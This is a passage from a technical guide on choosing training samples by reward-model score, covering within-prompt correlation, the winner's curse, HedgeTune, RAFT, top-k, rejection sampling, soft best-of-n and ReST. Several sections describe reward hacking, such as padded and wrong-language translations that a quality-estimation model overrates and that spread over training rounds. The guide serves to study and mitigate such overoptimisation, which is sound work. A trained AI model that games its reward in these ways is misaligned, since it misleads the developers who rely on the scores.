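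The judge can be a human rater, an automatic checker or a reward model trained on different data. Human raters should not see the scores. Two of them should judge some of the same responses, because their agreement shows how noisy the judgements are.

### Correlation within each prompt

Here are invented scores and judgements for three prompts with three candidates each, listed from the highest score to the lowest.

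| Prompt | Scores | Judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9, 8, 7 | 7, 9, 8 |
| Medium | 6, 5, 4 | 4, 6, 5 |
| Hard | 3, 2, 1 | 1, 3, 2 |

The correlation across all nine responses is 0.85, but top-1 selection would keep the worst response to every prompt, with a mean judgement of 4, while random selection would average 5. The pooled correlation is high only because scores and judgements are both high for the easy prompt and low for the hard one. Subtracting each prompt's mean score from its scores, and its mean judgement from its judgements, removes this effect. The correlation between the remaining values is −0.5. Replacing every score with its prompt's mean score would raise the pooled correlation to 0.95, even though such scores can't be used to rank the responses to a prompt.

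Something similar has happened in machine translation, where researchers rate automatic metrics by their correlation with human ratings. In *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) trained a metric that saw only the source text, so it gave every translation of a text the same score. For Chinese-to-English translation, this metric ranked fourth when they pooled all translations and joint last when they computed correlations separately for each source text. *Ties Matter* (2023) calls the first method "no-grouping" and the second "group-by-item".

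Landesberg's 0.47 was also a pooled figure. Within prompts, the correlation was only 0.27, and choosing the highest-scored of four captured 21% of the possible gain, meaning the difference between perfect and random selection. Landesberg repeated the test with five other scoring models on 500 of the prompts:

| Scoring model | Pooled correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Share of possible gain |
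|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

The last two columns nearly match, and the Gaussian model from the previous section explains why. Let m be the expected value of the largest of N standard Gaussian draws. Perfect selection gains m·σ_q in quality on average. The highest-scoring response has a score m·√(σ_q² + σ_e²) above the mean on average, but only a fraction ρ of that comes from quality rather than error, so the gain in quality is m·σ_q·√ρ. The share of the possible gain is therefore √ρ, which is also the correlation between score and quality. For example, a within-prompt correlation of 0.5 means a reliability of 0.25 and about half of the possible gain.

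The within-prompt correlation doesn't always match the share of the gain that selection captures. In a pilot with 24 prompts and four fresh samples per prompt from one model, the correlation was 0.29 but selection captured only 2% of the gain. The pilot was small enough that this gap could be chance. Landesberg suggests that best-of-4 becomes worthwhile at a within-prompt correlation of roughly 0.4.

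Noisy judgements make the reward model look worse than it is. If the raters' errors are independent, this can be corrected by dividing the correlation between scores and judgements by the square root of the within-prompt correlation between two raters. For example, if scores and judgements correlate at 0.40 and two raters correlate at 0.64, the corrected correlation is 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.50.

Developers who use a general language model to produce the scores should also count ties. In the main test, GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct values and the top score was almost always shared, so top-1 often chose at random among the tied responses. With two candidates, asking GPT-5 to compare the responses instead raised the share of the gain from 21% to 61%. With four candidates, however, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each response separately in both of Landesberg's smaller tests.

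The pooled correlation still matters for threshold selection, because it also selects between prompts. In the invented example, a cutoff of 6.5 would keep only the easy prompt's three responses, whose mean judgement is 8.

### Average quality at each score rank

A correlation describes all of the candidates, but top-1 uses only one per prompt. The plot shows what happens at the top. For each prompt, rank the candidates by score, with 1 as the highest, and then average the judgements at each rank over all prompts. These are the values that exact judgements would give for the two worked examples in the previous section, with N = 16:

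| Score rank | Gaussian error only | With 2% bad, high-scoring responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.35 |
| 2–4 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| 5–8 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 9–16 | −0.54 | −0.53 |

In the middle column, quality keeps rising up to rank 1, which supports strict selection. In the last column, quality peaks at ranks 2 to 4 and falls at rank 1, so the developer should distrust the highest-scored responses and read some of them to see what they have in common. If ranks 1 to 4 had equal quality, keeping all four would give four times as much data as keeping only the best, with no loss of quality.

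The two columns differ clearly only at rank 1, so a test that rarely includes top-ranked responses would miss the problem. The correlation could miss it too, because it is still 0.49 with the bad responses included, above Landesberg's 0.4, even though top-1 captures only about 22% of the possible gain.

### How many judgements the top ranks need

Each prompt has only one top-ranked response, so if a developer draws 64 candidates per prompt and judges a random 1,000 of all the candidates, only about 16 will be top-ranked. It is better to judge ranks 1 to 4 for every test prompt, plus a few random candidates from the lower ranks. Judging only two responses per prompt would be too few, because Wen and colleagues found that, for a fixed annotation budget, the reward model's accuracy predicted the optimised model's performance better when they used more responses per prompt.

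Subtracting the mean judgement at ranks 2 to 4 from the judgement at rank 1 for each prompt, then averaging over prompts, gives an estimate of whether quality falls at the top. If the per-prompt differences have standard deviation d over n prompts, their average has a standard error of d/√n. In the 2% example, d is about 1.7 and the average difference is −0.38, which equals two standard errors at about 80 prompts and three at about 180. With noisy judgements, more prompts are needed, and a difference half as large needs four times as many.

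Estimating the total gain from selection also takes many prompts. Landesberg's 95% interval for the share of the gain ran from 17% to 29% with labels for about 500 prompts, and from 19% to 23% with labels for all 5,000.

Rare, serious failures may hardly change an average, so they are worth counting separately. If n top-ranked responses contain no such failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. A sample of 100 with no failures is therefore compatible with a 3% failure rate, which would mean 300 bad examples in a top-1 dataset of 10,000.

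### Why the selecting model can't evaluate the result

The mean score of the kept responses overstates their quality because of the winner's curse. In the Gaussian example with N = 16, the mean score for top-1 was 2.50, twice the true value of 1.25.

A second reward model helps only if its errors differ from the first model's. Suppose the two models have the same error variance and their errors have correlation c. The second model's expected score for the selected responses is then 2.50 × (1 + c) / 2. With independent errors (c = 0), this is 1.25, the correct value. With c = 0.5 it is 1.87, and with c = 1 it is 2.50, the same as the first model's score. The second model therefore removes a fraction 1 − c of the overstatement.

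Reward models trained on the same comparisons or built from the same base model probably share many errors. Human judgements of a small sample of selected responses can show how much the reward model still overstates their quality. But human raters can share some of its errors too. If the labellers whose judgements trained the reward model liked confident answers, new raters may also like them. Checking the facts in the responses is a better way to detect that kind of error.

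*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) shows how misleading a reward model's scores for its own selections can be. The researchers used three reward models to select from up to 405 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Of the three, the standard Bradley-Terry model scored its own selections highest, but a separate "gold" reward model scored those selections lowest. Huang and colleagues similarly found that, on a set of school math problems with known answers (GSM8K), the selected responses kept scoring high as the number of responses to choose from grew, while the share of correct answers eventually fell.

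In some research, the gold model's scores are correct by definition. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* describes a common set-up in which the gold model produces the preferences that train the other reward models. A developer's second reward model, by contrast, is only another estimate.

### Setting N or a softness parameter with HedgeTune

HedgeTune, the method of Khalaf and colleagues, uses judged responses to find the N at which true quality peaks. As the previous section explained, best-of-n gives a response at score percentile u the weight n u^(n−1). If Q(u) is the mean quality at that percentile, expected quality stops changing with n when

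∫₀¹ Q(u) · (1 + n ln u) · u^(n−1) du = 0.

The factor 1 + n ln u is negative below the percentile e^(−1/n) and positive above it. At n = 16, it changes sign at about the 94th percentile. Increasing n moves weight from responses below that point to responses above it, and the equation finds the n at which this no longer makes a difference. The procedure is:

1. Collect responses that have both a score and an independent judgement.
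2. Convert the scores to percentiles between 0 and 1.
3. For a trial value of n, estimate the integral by summing over the sample, with the judgements in place of Q(u).
4. Adjust n until the sum is zero, and round to a whole number.

In Khalaf and colleagues' toy example, quality is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), so it rises until the 92nd percentile and then falls to zero. The equation gives n = √156, or about 12.5. On a scale where the best response has quality 1, expected quality is 0.19 at n = 1, 0.68 at n = 12 and 0.32 at n = 80.

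The method can also tune soft best-of-n, which draws n candidates and picks one at random with probability proportional to e^(λu). At λ = 0 every candidate is equally likely to be picked, and as λ grows the top-scored candidate becomes almost certain to be picked. HedgeTune looks for the λ at which quality and percentile have zero average covariance under these probabilities. Khalaf and colleagues report that this calculation can be numerically unstable. They designed both versions for answering users, but a developer could use the same random choice to select training samples.

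They tested the approach on small reward models trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, using a reward model from *AlpacaFarm* as a proxy for true quality. Where quality peaked and then fell, a well-chosen n reached the peak, and a well-chosen λ kept quality close to it as n grew. In some runs, the scores were misleading from the start, and the best setting was no selection at all (n = 1 or λ = 0). In others, quality fell or stayed flat at first and rose only at large n. If quality falls and then rises, the integral is zero at the worst n, so a developer should look at the whole curve before using that value.

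These tests used 12,600 judged responses for each of 800 prompts, about ten million in all. Collecting that many judgements is feasible with a second reward model but not with people. The results don't show how well HedgeTune works with a few hundred human judgements. With several prompts, the percentiles should be computed within each prompt, or differences in difficulty between prompts will distort Q(u).

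For a small labelled sample, a developer can compute the curve more simply from the average judgement at each rank. If each prompt has N ranked candidates, the highest-ranked of n chosen at random from them has rank r with probability C(N − r, n − 1) / C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Weighting the average judgement at each rank by this probability gives the expected quality for every n up to N. In the three-prompt example, the averages for ranks 1 to 3 are 4, 6 and 5, so expected quality is 5 at n = 1, 4.67 at n = 2 and 4 at n = 3. However the developer chooses n, they should measure its quality on new prompts, because the setting that looks best is also subject to the winner's curse.

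### Do benchmark scores predict useful selection?

Published benchmarks are useful for shortlisting reward models. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues introduced a test that mostly requires a reward model to pick the one correct response out of four. They also used 113 reward models to select from 16 responses to each prompt in seven other benchmarks. The models' average scores on the test had a correlation of 0.87 with average performance after selection. A high correlation is easier to obtain when models vary widely in quality, as these 113 did, so the test may be worse at distinguishing the few models on a shortlist.

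Benchmarks predict the results of reinforcement learning less well than those of best-of-n. Malik and colleagues trained a model with 17 of the reward models. All the reasonably good ones gave similar results, unless the reward model had a different base model from the model being trained or had learned from different prompts. Performance then dropped, even for some reward models with top benchmark scores. Wen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.75 between accuracy and best-of-n results but 0.61 for reinforcement learning, and reward models with similar accuracy sometimes gave quite different results. One round of filtered training selects its data the same way best-of-n does, so the best-of-n figures are probably the better guide to that data's quality.

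*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a paper on training reasoning models, reports that a higher score on the original RewardBench did not always mean better chat performance after reinforcement learning. The developers suspect that differences above about 90% accuracy matter little and that a reward model's vulnerability to exploitation matters more. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites evidence that pessimistic evaluations, which look for a reward model's weaknesses, predict results better than average performance does.

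*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports much weaker correlations for reward models that must adapt to individual users. The rank correlation with best-of-n results was only 0.09 for each of two existing benchmarks and 0.26 for the new one. The comparison probably covers just six reward models, because every rank correlation in it is an odd multiple of 1/35, which is always the case when six items are ranked without ties. With so few models, neither the low correlations nor the difference between them is strong evidence.

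## Keeping the highest-scored one or few samples for each prompt

If a developer's test shows that the highest-scored response to a prompt is usually the best one, the simplest rule is to train on that response alone. If the highest-scored responses turn out to be worse than lower-ranked ones, the developer can keep several responses per prompt or choose among them partly at random. Either change limits the influence of responses that the reward model scores too highly, but it also lowers the average quality of the data for prompts where the highest-scored response was the best.

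### RAFT, line by line

The standard top-1 method is *RAFT*, short for reward-ranked fine-tuning. The developer chooses a batch size b, a number of candidates N (the paper writes K) and a sampling temperature. Each round then has these steps:

1. Draw b prompts from the training set.
2. For each prompt, sample N responses from the current model.
3. Score every response with the reward model.
4. For each prompt, keep the response with the highest score and discard the other N − 1.
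5. Fine-tune the current model on the b kept responses.
6. Return to step 1 with the updated model, and stop when the average score no longer rises.

The main experiment used a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, 2,048 prompts per round and a reward model that agreed with human choices on 75.5% of validation pairs. The starting model's average score on held-out prompts was 0.77. These are the scores after training:

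| N | Temperature | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.7 | 2.20 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 2.18 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 2.14 |
| 16 | 0.85 | 2.25 |
| 32 | 0.85 | 2.33 |
| 32 | 1.0 | 2.29 |

More candidates helped, but with diminishing returns. If all scores lie in a range of width B, the mean score of best-of-N exceeds that of a single response by at most B√(½ log N), and this limit rises by only 29% between N = 8 and N = 32. Training time rose only from 5 hours with 8 candidates to about 7 hours with 32, partly because training with 32 took 10 to 12 rounds instead of 15 to 18.

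*RAFT* therefore recommends the largest N that the computing budget allows. That advice is safe only while higher reward-model scores mean better responses, and the table reports only those scores. In a human comparison on 100 prompts, the model trained with N = 32 won 40 times, the one trained with N = 8 won 24 times, and the rest were ties. Using 32 candidates was therefore probably still an improvement over 8 with this reward model, although a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time. In the *AlpacaFarm* simulation, however, quality fell beyond N = 16.

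Temperature mattered less than N. At the start of training, the best of eight responses scored 3.41 on average at temperature 0.7 and 2.48 at 1.0, but the trained models scored almost the same. The model trained at 1.0 also used a more varied vocabulary. *RAFT* suggests using the highest temperature at which the model still writes sensibly, with a larger N to make up for the lower scores.

A developer can also rank the candidates by the score minus β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)), where π is the current model and π₀ the original one. This penalises responses that training has already made more likely. The two models are identical in the first round, so the adjustment has no effect if the developer plans only one round. Over a full run with N = 8, a β of 0.1 kept the model closer to the original and lowered the final score from 2.14 to 2.03.

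### The case for keeping only the winner

Top-1 selection gives each prompt exactly one training example, so it preserves the developer's chosen mix of easy and hard prompts. (If the training loss averages over tokens, prompts with long responses still have more weight.) However, top-1 keeps a response even when all N samples are bad.

The rule uses only the order of the scores within a prompt, so an error that shifts or rescales all of a prompt's scores together doesn't affect it. *RAFT* hypothesizes that this makes the method more robust to reward errors than reinforcement learning, which uses the size of the reward. But ranking doesn't protect against an error that raises one response above the others, which is the kind that causes the winner's curse.

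When the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, as in the earlier Gaussian example, top-1 also gives the highest expected quality of any rule that selects by score within a prompt.

### Translation models trained on padded and wrong-language output

He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, applied RAFT to translation and documented how top-1 selection fails when a few bad outputs get very high scores. Their reward came from a quality-estimation model, which predicts a translation's quality from the source text and the translation, without a reference translation. In each round, they sampled eight translations of each of 1,024 texts at temperature 0.85 and trained on the highest-scored translation of each text.

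One of their Chinese-to-English examples is a heading about how to drink Red Label whisky. The quality-estimation model gave a correct translation a score of 2.84. It gave 5.60 to a version that continued with five invented rules, such as never drinking alone, and 4.58 to a translation into German. With these three candidates, top-1 would train the model to pad its translations, and top-2 would keep both bad ones.

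The damage was greatest for NLLB, a 1.3-billion-parameter translation model, on language pairs with little training data. The table shows its scores on BLEURT, a learned metric that compares a translation with a human reference and agrees well with human judgement.

| Direction | Before RAFT | After RAFT | After RAFT with exclusion rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Ukrainian | 70.2 | 72.5 | 71.3 |
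| Ukrainian to English | 62.7 | 33.2 | 67.0 |
| Ukrainian to Czech | 61.5 | 29.7 | 70.3 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 43.4 | 30.1 | 55.1 |
| Average | 59.4 | 41.4 | 65.9 |

Average BLEURT fell by 18.0 points, although one of the four translation directions improved. COMET, another reference-based metric, rose by 2.4 points over the same training, so a developer using it as the independent check would have judged the run a success. When He and colleagues inspected the outputs, they found many translations in the wrong language. They suggest that COMET missed the problem because it resembles the quality-estimation model that had selected the data.

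Padded and wrong-language outputs were rare early in training but could surge later. To see why, suppose that 0.1% of candidates have a fault that makes the reward model always rank them first, and that each retrained model reproduces its training data exactly. If we keep the best of eight samples for each prompt, the share of faulty outputs rises to 0.8% after one round, then to 6%, 40% and 98% over the next three. Someone who read 50 outputs after the first round would probably find no faulty ones.

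The fix was to set the score to minus infinity for any translation whose length relative to the source fell outside an accepted range, or whose language was wrong according to a language detector. The best remaining candidate then became the training example. With these rules, average BLEURT rose by 6.6 points over the starting model instead of falling by 18.0. For a LLaMA model on the same language pairs, where plain RAFT had caused no visible harm, the rules barely changed the result, which was 69.5 with them and 69.6 without. If every candidate for a prompt breaks a rule, the developer should drop the prompt, because all eight would have the same score and the selection would return an arbitrary bad response.

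Such rules catch only faults that someone has already noticed and can easily detect. He et al. point out that invented content is much harder to detect than a wrong length, and language detectors are unreliable for the least-resourced languages.

Top-1 training can also harm abilities that the reward model never scores. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) ran the same loop on a 3-billion-parameter model with a reward for helpful and harmless dialogue. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension steadily got worse. Averaging the model's weights from before and after training gave a better trade-off between reward and these abilities than almost all the other remedies they tried. They didn't compare top-1 with looser selection, so the result doesn't show whether keeping only the best sample caused the decline.

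### What top-k changes

If the highest-scored response to a prompt is bad, keeping the top k responses reduces its share of the training data for that prompt. The next table shows other values of k for the earlier N = 16 example, in which 2% of candidates are bad but score above nearly everything else.

| k | Mean quality, Gaussian error only | Mean quality, with 2% bad responses | Bad share of kept data |
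|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.35 | 28% |
| 2 | 1.08 | 0.61 | 16% |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 11% |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 8% |
| 8 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 4% |
| 16 | 0.00 | −0.04 | 2% |

The second column shows how quality falls as k grows when the reward model has no hidden defect. Moving from one response to two lowers quality by 0.17, and moving to eight more than halves it. When the bad responses are included, k = 2 already achieves most of the possible improvement. A developer who suspects that the top-scored response is occasionally bad, but can't measure this, therefore has good reason to try k = 2 or 3 before a looser rule.

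As long as a fault is rare and always ranks first, keeping the top k of N samples multiplies its share by about N/k, which here is 16 for top-1 and 4 for top-4. A larger k slows the fault's spread over several rounds but doesn't stop it. In the translation calculation, keeping four of eight samples would roughly double the share each round, so the fault would pass 80% in the tenth round instead of the fourth. That is still within the 20 rounds for which He et al. trained NLLB.

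#### When all the top candidates share a fault

Keeping the top k responses dilutes the reward model's errors only if some of those responses are good. If 30% of candidates have a fault that makes the reward model rank them above the rest, then with N = 16, all four responses kept by top-4 will have the fault on about 75% of prompts. Length is a typical example, because most models can easily write longer answers, and a reward model with a length bias will rank several of them at the top. The remedy is to correct the score or use a rule to exclude responses with the fault, as in the translation experiments.

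Hard prompts have a similar problem even without a bias. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested methods that use earlier answers to a mathematics problem to help a model write better ones. One method gave the model the k highest-scored answers, whatever their scores. The paper's explanation for that method's weaker results is that, when good answers are rare, the top k may all be wrong and merely better than the rest. In training, top-k can therefore add several wrong answers for hard prompts, where top-1 would have added only one.

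#### Near-duplicates

Top-k also fails if the k responses are nearly the same. A reward model gives similar responses similar scores, so near-copies of an overrated response tend to rank together at the top. If four of sixteen candidates are versions of the same padded answer, top-4 may keep all four, so the prompt contributes only padded answers, with four times the weight they would have under top-1. Low sampling temperatures make this more likely.

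*From Clicks to Preference* (2025), which describes a system that suggests follow-up queries to chatbot users, deals with this by removing duplicates before selecting the top k. The developers sampled 50 suggestions for each context, ranked them by score, removed duplicates while keeping the higher-scored copy, and trained on the top three that remained. Removing duplicates after selecting the top three would have left some contexts with a single suggestion. Exact matching finds few duplicates among long responses, so a developer needs a measure of similarity, such as the overlap in wording or in final answers.

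### The top k for each prompt or the top K overall

The pooled variant described in the first section keeps the K highest-scored responses across all prompts, which can greatly change the mix of prompts. Suppose each prompt has 16 candidates, and the average scores across prompts and the scores within each prompt are both Gaussian with the same variance. If K equals the number of prompts, the pooled rule keeps as many responses as top-1, but about 64% of prompts contribute none, while a prompt whose average is two standard deviations above the mean contributes about 7 of its 16.

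Whether that is good depends on why the averages differ. The pooled rule improves the data if some prompts drew better responses, and the *Poolwise* results suggest that score levels do reflect such differences. But if the reward model scores one topic or language higher regardless of quality, the rule fills the data with that topic or language. Even in the first case, it removes the hard prompts, from which the model has the most to learn. A developer can limit this loss by capping the number of responses per prompt. Pooling is equivalent to using a single cutoff set at the K-th highest score, so it shares the other properties of threshold selection.

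Lambert's companion code pairs each version with a control that keeps the same number of responses at random, either per prompt or overall. If the model trained on high-scoring responses doesn't beat its control, selecting by reward score didn't help on those prompts. Each version needs its own control because selecting the top responses overall changes the mix of prompts as well as the responses.

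### How large k should be

More responses per prompt make the training data less dependent on the luck of sampling. Amin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Mode Lottery*, separate this luck into two parts. For M prompts with k randomly chosen responses each, the variance of the average training loss is

V_x / M + V_y / (M k),

where V_x measures how much the expected loss differs between prompts and V_y how much the loss differs between responses to the same prompt. Increasing k shrinks only the V_y term. If V_y is twice V_x, the variance (in units of V_x / M) is 3 for k = 1, 2 for k = 2, 1.5 for k = 4 and 1.125 for k = 16, and no number of extra responses brings it below 1.

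If a prompt costs C_p and each response costs C_r, the variance for a fixed budget is lowest at

k* = √( (V_y / V_x) · (C_p / C_r) ).

If V_y / V_x = 2 and a prompt costs eight times as much as a response, k* is 4. In filtered self-training, the developer generates and scores all N candidates whatever k is, so the cost of doing this belongs in C_p, and C_r is only the cost of training on one more response. This raises k*.

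The formula assumes that responses are chosen at random, so it doesn't account for the lower quality of lower-ranked responses or for the way extra responses dilute a bad winner. Amin and colleagues also want a model that reproduces the full range of valid answers, whereas most developers who filter by reward have a different aim. They show that choosing the k highest-scored responses is biased for this purpose, unlike choosing at random. In one of their simulations, selecting by reward alone pushed training in a direction that conflicted with this aim. They propose selecting responses for both quality and difference from those already chosen, which would also help against near-duplicates.

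Few experiments vary only k. In their fine-tuning tests, Amin and colleagues found that training on several responses per prompt helped most when valid responses were diverse and prompts were not repetitive, and that the gains levelled off as k grew. Those tests focused on random selection. *CRAFT* (2026), a study of image generators, varied the pooled K. Training on the 100 highest-scored of 2,312 samples beat training on all 2,312 on every metric. A random 500 and the lowest-scored 500 also did worse than the top 100. These results favour strict selection, but all 2,312 samples had already passed a reward filter, and the study did not test an intermediate K such as the top 500. Scoring errors may also differ between images and text.

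Neither experiment shows how many top-scored responses to keep per prompt when training a language model with a noisy reward. A developer could test this by training separate models with k = 1, 2 and 4, using the same set of scored candidates for all three, and comparing the models with judgements not used in the selection. Each run should have the same number of training steps. Otherwise the k = 4 model, with four times as many examples as the k = 1 model, would also train four times as long, and the comparison couldn't separate the effect of k from the effect of longer training.

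### Giving every candidate a chance

Top-k selection keeps the k-th response and discards the next one, even if their scores differ by only 0.01. Weighted selection instead keeps each response with a probability that rises with its score.

#### Statistical rejection sampling

The method of Liu and colleagues, called statistical rejection sampling optimization (RSO), derives the acceptance formula in the first section from the distribution that best trades off score against KL divergence. If π₀ is the model that generates the candidates, that distribution is

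π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(s(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Classical rejection sampling accepts a draw from π₀ with probability π* / (M π₀), where M is the largest value that π* / π₀ can take. Here that ratio is exp(s / β) / Z, so M is exp(s_max / β) / Z. Dividing one by the other cancels Z, which nobody could compute, and leaves

P(accept) = exp((s − s_max) / β).

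Nobody knows the highest score among all possible responses either, so Liu and colleagues use the highest score in the sample:

1. Sample 64 responses and score them.
2. Find s_max among the responses not yet accepted.
3. For each of those responses, draw a random number u between 0 and 1, and accept the response if u is below exp((s − s_max) / β).
4. Set the accepted responses aside and return to step 2 until there are eight.

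With β near zero, the method keeps the top 8 of 64 samples, and with a very large β it keeps a random eight. Offsets between prompts don't affect it, as with top-k, because only s − s_max matters. But it depends on the scale of the scores, which top-k does not, so a developer who changes reward models has to choose β again.

Step 2 is important when the scores contain outliers. Suppose β is 0.5, a bad response scores 5, and the best ordinary response scores 2.5. In the first pass, the ordinary response has only an e^(−5), or 0.7%, chance of being kept. If the developer stopped after that pass, the method would behave almost like top-1 on prompts where the highest-scored response is bad. The procedure instead removes the outlier and recalculates s_max, so the outlier takes only one of the eight places.

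Liu and colleagues compared β values of 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5 on a summarisation task and got the best result with 0.5, not with the strictest setting. Errors in the scores can't explain this, because the same reward model selected the samples and evaluated the results. One possible reason is that they trained on preference pairs, and pairs drawn from the top eight samples may be too similar to teach much.

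Human raters also preferred the system trained on RSO samples. When choosing among summaries from three systems trained with the same loss, they picked it 48% of the time, compared with 10% for the one trained on unselected samples from the model and 21% for the one trained on the original human preference data. For dialogue, the figures were 31%, 22% and 15%. This is good evidence that moderate selection is better than no selection, but the raters didn't compare RSO with top-k.

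#### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n, which the previous section introduced with HedgeTune, picks one of N candidates at random with probability proportional to e^(λu), where u is the score's percentile and 1/λ is the temperature. The raw score can replace u. With raw scores and λ = 2, the top response to prompt B from the first section (score 1.1) has a 46% chance of being picked, the next (0.8) has 25% and the third (0.5) has 14%. A developer can build training data by drawing one response per prompt this way, or several without replacement.

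When the reward model is noisy, it matters a lot whether soft selection uses raw scores or percentiles. With raw scores and λ = 2, a bad response that scores 5 gets about 148 times the weight of an ordinary one that scores 2.5, so soft selection hardly differs from top-1. If the developer first replaces each score with its rank divided by 16 and sets λ = 10, the top response gets 46% of the weight and the second gets 25%, however large the gap between their scores. Percentiles therefore protect better against outliers, but they discard real information about large differences in quality.

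#### Bounds on regret under a noisy reward

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, analyse the percentile version. They put true quality q on the same scale from 0 to 1, and measure regret as the shortfall from the best possible response. They describe the reward model's error by

ε_λ = (1/λ) · log E[ exp(λ (q − s)²) ],

where the average is over responses from the unselected model. At λ = 0, this is the ordinary mean squared error. As λ grows, it approaches the largest squared error on any response. For example, if the error is 0.1 on 98% of responses and 0.9 on the other 2%, ε_λ is 0.026 at λ = 0, 0.16 at λ = 5 and 0.81 in the limit. The regret of soft best-of-n is then at most

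√ε_λ · (√C_s + √C_q) + √( 2 log(1 + (C_s − 1)/N) ) + log(C_q) / λ.

C_q is 1 divided by the probability that the unselected model produces a response of the highest quality, and C_s is 1 divided by the probability that it produces one with the highest score. The last term is the loss from choosing partly at random, and it disappears as λ grows. The first term increases with λ because stricter selection amplifies the effect of rare large errors. With no errors, ordinary best-of-n gives the best bound. With a few large errors and small C_q, a moderate λ can give a better one.

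The bound is too loose for a developer to use in choosing λ. Regret on this scale never exceeds 1, but the first term in the example is already 3.2 at the ordinary mean squared error if C_s and C_q are both 100. For long responses, the probability of producing any particular best response is far below 1 in 100.

The paper also reports an experiment with up to 256 candidates, in which a language model judged how harmless the selected responses were. Using more candidates worked well with a strong reward model. With a weak one, best-of-n got worse when there were many candidates, and soft selection reduced the decline. The weak model's scores stayed within roughly 0.48 to 0.52 throughout, however, so soft selection avoided a loss but brought almost no gain.

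A lower bound from Huang and colleagues (2025) shows how much any method could achieve. Whatever rule a developer uses to select from sampled responses, there are cases where its regret is at least ¼ √(C ε²), with ε² the mean squared error and C the coverage coefficient of the comparison model. Jain, Bhattad and Ray Chowdhury (2026), in *Privacy Without Regret*, prove that soft best-of-n on raw scores matches this limit up to a constant factor if the errors are Gaussian, N is large enough and the temperature is

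σ* = ε / √C.

The best temperature is therefore higher when the reward model is less accurate, and lower when the model being trained rarely reaches the target. With ε = 0.35 and C = 2, σ* is about 0.25. The N that counts as "large enough" grows exponentially as the temperature falls. Jain and colleagues put it at about 10,000 for scores from 0 to 5 and a temperature of 1.

#### The differentially private version

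Jain and colleagues arrived at soft best-of-n while working on privacy. A reward model learns from people's preferences, so its selections can reveal something about those people. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can change the probability of any output, and a smaller "privacy budget" means a stricter limit. Their method adds noise from a Gumbel distribution with scale σ to each score and returns the response with the highest noisy score, which is equivalent to soft best-of-n with temperature σ.

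If one person's data can change a score by at most Δ, the privacy guarantee requires σ to be at least 2Δ divided by the privacy budget. For Δ = 0.1 and a budget of 0.8, that minimum is 0.25, the same as σ* in the example above. At that budget or a larger one, the privacy requirement doesn't make the selected responses worse, because a developer who wanted the best responses would set σ to 0.25 anyway. But the guarantee covers only one selection, and each further selection uses up more of the budget. Building a training set from thousands of prompts would need much more noise or a much larger budget.

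They tested the method with four reward models, selecting from 4,096 responses by a small language model. Each cell gives the percentage change in accuracy compared with no selection, first for ordinary best-of-n and then for the noisy version.

| Test | Oasst | Gemma | Llama | Armo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | −5.2 / 0.3 | −1.9 / 1.2 | 7.6 / 6.9 | 6.5 / 5.8 |
| MMLU (mathematics and chemistry) | 2.5 / 2.3 | 5.5 / 4.2 | −12.7 / 1.9 | 8.4 / 3.4 |
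| MATH (competition mathematics) | −5.2 / 1.3 | 2.1 / 2.9 | 10.8 / 9.1 | 6.1 / 4.5 |

Ordinary best-of-n reduced accuracy in four of the twelve cases, while the noisy version never did. In seven of the other eight, the noisy version improved accuracy less than ordinary best-of-n. The Llama reward model was the best of the four on two tests and by far the worst on the third, so a developer whose prompts cover several subjects should check the reward model on each subject. Self-training rarely uses thousands of candidates per prompt, and the differences would probably be smaller with 16 or 32.

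#### Weighting the loss instead of the choice

A developer can also keep every response and multiply each one's training loss by a weight that rises with its score. *Unified Text-Image Generation with Weakness-Targeted Post-Training* (2026) compared this with a score cutoff for a model that generates images. The cutoff kept 57% of 357,300 samples and gave them equal weight. Weighting gave better results on every benchmark reported, and on several the model trained with the cutoff was no better than the starting model. But a cutoff that keeps more than half of the samples is very lenient, so the experiment doesn't show that weighting would beat top-1 or top-3.

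## Keeping every sample above a threshold

Top-1 and top-k selection keep a fixed number of responses per prompt, however low their scores. A threshold keeps every response that scores high enough, so the number kept varies from prompt to prompt. This can exclude prompts that produced only bad responses, but easy prompts may supply most of the training data.

### ReST: one set of samples, several cutoffs

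The best-known threshold method is ReST, short for reinforced self-training, which Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* and tested on machine translation. Sampling is expensive, so they used each set of samples for several stages of fine-tuning:

1. Sample many translations of each source sentence from the current model, score them with a reward model, and add them to the original human translations.
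2. Set a cutoff τ above the model's average score, and fine-tune on every translation that scores higher.
3. Raise τ and fine-tune the resulting model on the smaller set that still passes, with a lower learning rate.
4. Repeat step 3 up to the highest cutoff, then return to step 1 with the final model.

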